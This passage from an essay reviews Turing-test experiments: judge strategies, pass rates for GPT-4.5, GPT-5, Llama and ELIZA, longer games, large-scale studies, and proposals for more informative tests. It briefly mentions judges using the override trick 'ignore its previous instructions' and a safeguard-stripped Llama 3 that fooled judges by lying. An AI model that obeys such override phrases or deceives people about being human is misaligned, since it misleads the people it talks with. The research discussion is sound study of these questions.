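The judges mostly made conversation. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. In 19 per cent they simply asked whether their partner was human. Questions of the kind Turing had in mind, about knowledge and reasoning, came up in 12 per cent. (A game could count under several headings.)

Judges who asked about the weather or about human experiences were the least accurate, perhaps because people have written a lot about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, which gives a model plenty to imitate. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for making a chatbot misbehave, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges used these strategies, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

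When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style (27 per cent), such as a typing error, or how the conversation flowed (23 per cent). Others said they could just tell. The verdicts most likely to be right were based on how a partner handled questions and what it didn't know. One judge chose correctly because the other partner always answered a question with a question.

*A moral Turing test* reports a similar result for short written justifications of moral and other choices. Readers could tell human justifications from machine ones more often than chance but less than 75 per cent of the time, and their guesses depended partly on length, typing errors and the use of "I". They also agreed less with a justification if they believed a machine had written it, whether or not one had.

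None of this requires much of the abilities at issue in the argument about conversational partners. The median conversation in the five-minute games was eight messages long, about four of them from the judge. That leaves the judge little room to tell a partner something, correct it, and check later whether the correction registered. Language models do badly in exchanges of this kind. A program could therefore pass such a test and still have every weakness that the studies of longer conversations found.

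### Longer games

Jones and Bergen ran a second experiment to see whether more time would help. Games now lasted 15 minutes, and a typical conversation had 22 messages. By the same reckoning, a table that covered eleven 30-character messages from the judge would need about 10⁹⁹ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 took its place. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and Llama won 56 per cent. ELIZA won 17 per cent.

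Both models passed again, but the extra time seems to have helped the judges. All the judges came from Prolific, so their results are best compared with the Prolific column in the table, where Llama had won 65 per cent and ELIZA 27. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but both scores fell by about the same amount. GPT-5's result is harder to compare with GPT-4.5's 76 per cent, because the model changed as well as the time.

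Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit in an experiment they first described in January 2025, and got a very different result. They wanted to follow Turing's instructions as exactly as possible. Turing asked whether judges go wrong as often with a machine as they do in a game where a man pretends to be a woman, not whether they do worse than some fixed percentage. So the researchers ran both games 37 times each at a university in New Zealand, with the judge in a separate room from the other players. Judges found the woman in 16 of the 37 games with a man, and the person in 36 of the 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo.

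Temtsin and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say that language models pass, and suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier successes. Their figures don't support that explanation very well. The games against GPT-4-Turbo lasted 14 minutes on average, slightly less than the games in which GPT-5 and Llama passed, and the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right.

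The model and its instructions are a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and the researchers told it to pose as a student at the same university and write up to two sentences "in formal language", with frequent grammatical errors. Real students rarely chat like that. Without a persona, the newer GPT-4o also lost about four games in five in San Diego. So the experiment is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo, with those instructions, could not pass for a student, but weak evidence about the best models of 2025 and weaker still about those of late 2026.

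The game with the man and the woman is still useful because it gives a standard for how well people ordinarily pretend. Judges in that game were right 43 per cent of the time. In the San Diego games, judges were right 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5, 41 per cent against GPT-5 and 44 per cent against Llama in both lengths of game. The comparison is rough because the judges and conditions were different, but by Turing's own standard the models with a persona would have passed or come very close.

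Results from other settings are mixed too. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model passed a test in Finnish with 36 participants, who each asked at least three questions. But in *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who listened to spoken dialogues judged correctly about 73 per cent of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45 per cent on the same task.

### Seventy-two thousand verdicts

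*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) had far more judges than Jones and Bergen's study. Its 1,916 human judges gave 72,191 verdicts on six tasks, including captioning pictures, associating words and holding a conversation. In most of the tests, a judge saw one finished piece of work and said whether a person or a machine had produced it.

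Judges who only read transcripts, as Colby's had, recognised human speakers 66 per cent of the time and machines 47 per cent, an average of 57 per cent where guessing would give 50. Zhang and colleagues also had judges question one person and one program themselves, and every judge then identified GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly. Its replies sometimes revealed that it was an AI, and they differed in speed and length from those of the people, who typed on their phones.

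The researchers tried again with a version of Llama 3 that had its safeguards turned off. The judges' method had caught the earlier model every time, but in 188 games with this one it sometimes failed, mainly because this model would lie. The judges got better as the conversation went on.

In the study, readers judged BlenderBot, a chatbot from before ChatGPT, to be human 67 per cent of the time when it talked to another program, compared with 64 per cent for the speakers in real human conversations. Yet BlenderBot had done little better than guessing on Ruis and colleagues' test of implicature. A program can apparently seem more human than people do while being barely able to tell what "I have to work" means as an answer to an invitation.

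The conversations contained clues to which speakers were machines, but people had to know how to find them. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to label single sentences from the conversations as human or machine. It recognised machines 67 per cent of the time, 20 percentage points better than people who had read the whole conversation, and BlenderBot was the *easiest* program for it to recognise. But the classifier had learned from many labelled examples, while the people had seen none. When it was trained on only a few, it did no better than people who had also had some practice. The 33 AI experts who took the test were also better than other people at recognising machines.

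In the picture-captioning task, the programs that wrote the most accurate captions weren't consistently the ones that passed for human, so passing for human isn't a reliable sign that a program does a task well.

### Making a pass worth something

How much a pass shows about some ability depends on a ratio:

P(pass, if the program has the ability) / P(pass, if it lacks the ability)

If the two probabilities are equal, passing is not evidence. Most Turing tests have estimated only the top of this ratio. Colby estimated the bottom with his random version of PARRY and found it was as large as the top. Jones and Bergen estimated it with ELIZA and found it was much smaller. But ELIZA lacks almost everything, so its failure shows only that a program needs more than ELIZA has, not whether it needs syntax, knowledge of the world or a memory of the conversation.

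A more informative test would have judges talk to a model and to damaged copies of it, all with the same persona. One copy would receive the words of each message in alphabetical order, so it couldn't use word order to tell who did what to whom. Another would see only the judge's latest message. If the full model were judged human in 55 per cent of its games and the copy without a memory in 52, passing would not show that a model keeps track of what its partner has said. The damaged copies might do very well in five minutes of small talk if the persona were a laconic teenager.

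The judges would need to demand more of their partners. Jones and Bergen suggest paying judges for correct verdicts, recruiting experts, and letting judges practise with feedback, though a little practice made no significant difference in Zhang and colleagues' study. Giving judges a plan would probably help more. They could mention a fact early, correct it in passing, and later ask something that depends on the correction. They could also use a word in an invented sense and see whether their partner picks it up. If the model is allowed to play someone young, bored and badly informed, the human partner should play the same character, so that this excuse for poor answers no longer favours the machine. Temtsin and colleagues recommend allowing at least 44 minutes for each game, which would have been enough for nearly all their man-and-woman games.

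*Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI research centre at Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* that objects to judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a person. There is a good case for this objection, because pretending to be a person rewards a model for hiding what it knows and saying as little as possible, and a partner at an information desk should do neither. But in the Turing test, unlike a multiple-choice test, the judge can ask anything and follow up a weak answer, so nobody can prepare the replies in advance. A test could keep that and let the program say what it is. A judge planning a journey to Vancouver would question a clerk and a program for as long as she liked, then mark both on whether their answers would have got her there.
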